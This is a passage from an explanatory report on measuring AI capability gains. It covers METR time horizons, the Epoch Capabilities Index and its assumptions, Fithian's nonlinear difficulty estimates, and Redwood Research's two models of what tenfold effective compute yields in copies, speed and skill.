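Analysing each task separately avoids the problem, but the slope k in the formula 2^(d/k) must then be measured the same way. METR's k describes success averaged over mixed tasks, which flattens the curve. Dividing a per-task gain by that flatter slope would overstate the new horizon.

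#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index, which applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, because individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The index uses the formula for a person answering a question, with a slope a added for each benchmark. A model with ability θ has log-odds of a(θ − b) on a benchmark with difficulty b, so an enhancement that adds d to the log-odds on that benchmark is worth d/a index points.

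For example, in Epoch's data, GPT-5 nano has an index of 138.8 and scores 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has an index of 142.0 and scores 19%. If both scores lay exactly on the benchmark's curve, its slope would be about 0.31, and a log-odds gain of 1 would equal about 3.2 index points. On a benchmark with twice the slope, the same gain would equal 1.6 points. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark with a steep curve also saturates quickly, while one with a shallow curve separates models over a wider range.

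With an index like this, researchers can keep comparing models after one test saturates, because harder tests take over.

Measuring gains in index points relies on three assumptions. The first is that the logistic curve is right. Because Epoch fits it to the average score on each benchmark, a test that mixes easy and hard questions can break this assumption, as in the table above. The second is that a single number describes ability. A web browser helps with research tasks but not with mental arithmetic, so a scaffold's gain in index points depends on which benchmarks the analyst includes. The third is that the spacing between index points is meaningful. Replacing the logistic curve with another S-shaped one could stretch some parts of the index and compress others while leaving the models in the same order.

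Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, combined the two approaches. Fithian used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR assumes a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

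This could make a constant gain look like a shrinking one. Suppose each doubling of task length adds 0.1 log-odds of difficulty in the flat stretch and 0.6 elsewhere, and a scaffold adds 0.3 to every model's log-odds. The scaffold then multiplies a 3-minute horizon by 8, to 24 minutes, but lengthens a 2-hour horizon only to about 2 hours 50 minutes. The weaker model appears to benefit far more, although both gained the same 0.3 log-odds. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line.

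### From effective compute to capability

A compute-equivalent gain doesn't show how much more capable the model becomes. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research gives estimates of this, which it calls speculative, for models at or above the level of the best human experts.

One proposal measures quality by rank among human professionals. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would give three times as many copies of the model, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as from 2,000th best to 100th best. The other proposal uses the same figures for copies and speed but measures quality in standard deviations of human ability, with a gain of about 1.2 for each tenfold increase.

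The two proposals can't both describe a constant gain. In a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone four above ranks about 63rd. Rising from the median to one standard deviation above it improves a person's rank about 3-fold, while rising from three to four improves it about 43-fold, so a constant gain in standard deviations is a growing gain in rank. Conversely, a 20-fold improvement in rank equals a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations for someone who starts at one and about 0.8 for someone who starts at three.

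The evidence for the standard-deviation model comes from tests that people also take. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Each step from OpenAI's o1-preview to o1 to o3 was also about one standard deviation on competitive programming and on the AIME maths competition. Redwood Research finds these even steps more consistent with standard deviations than with ranks. But it thinks ranks might predict better near the level of the best people, where the standard-deviation model seems to predict progress that is too fast.

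Neither model determines how much the extra ability is worth. In AI research, the best people at a company achieve much more than the median researcher, so Redwood Research expects returns to greater ability to continue for a while past the human range. In other fields, an AI six standard deviations more able than the best person might do the job only slightly better, even if every tenfold increase in effective compute had added the same amount of ability.
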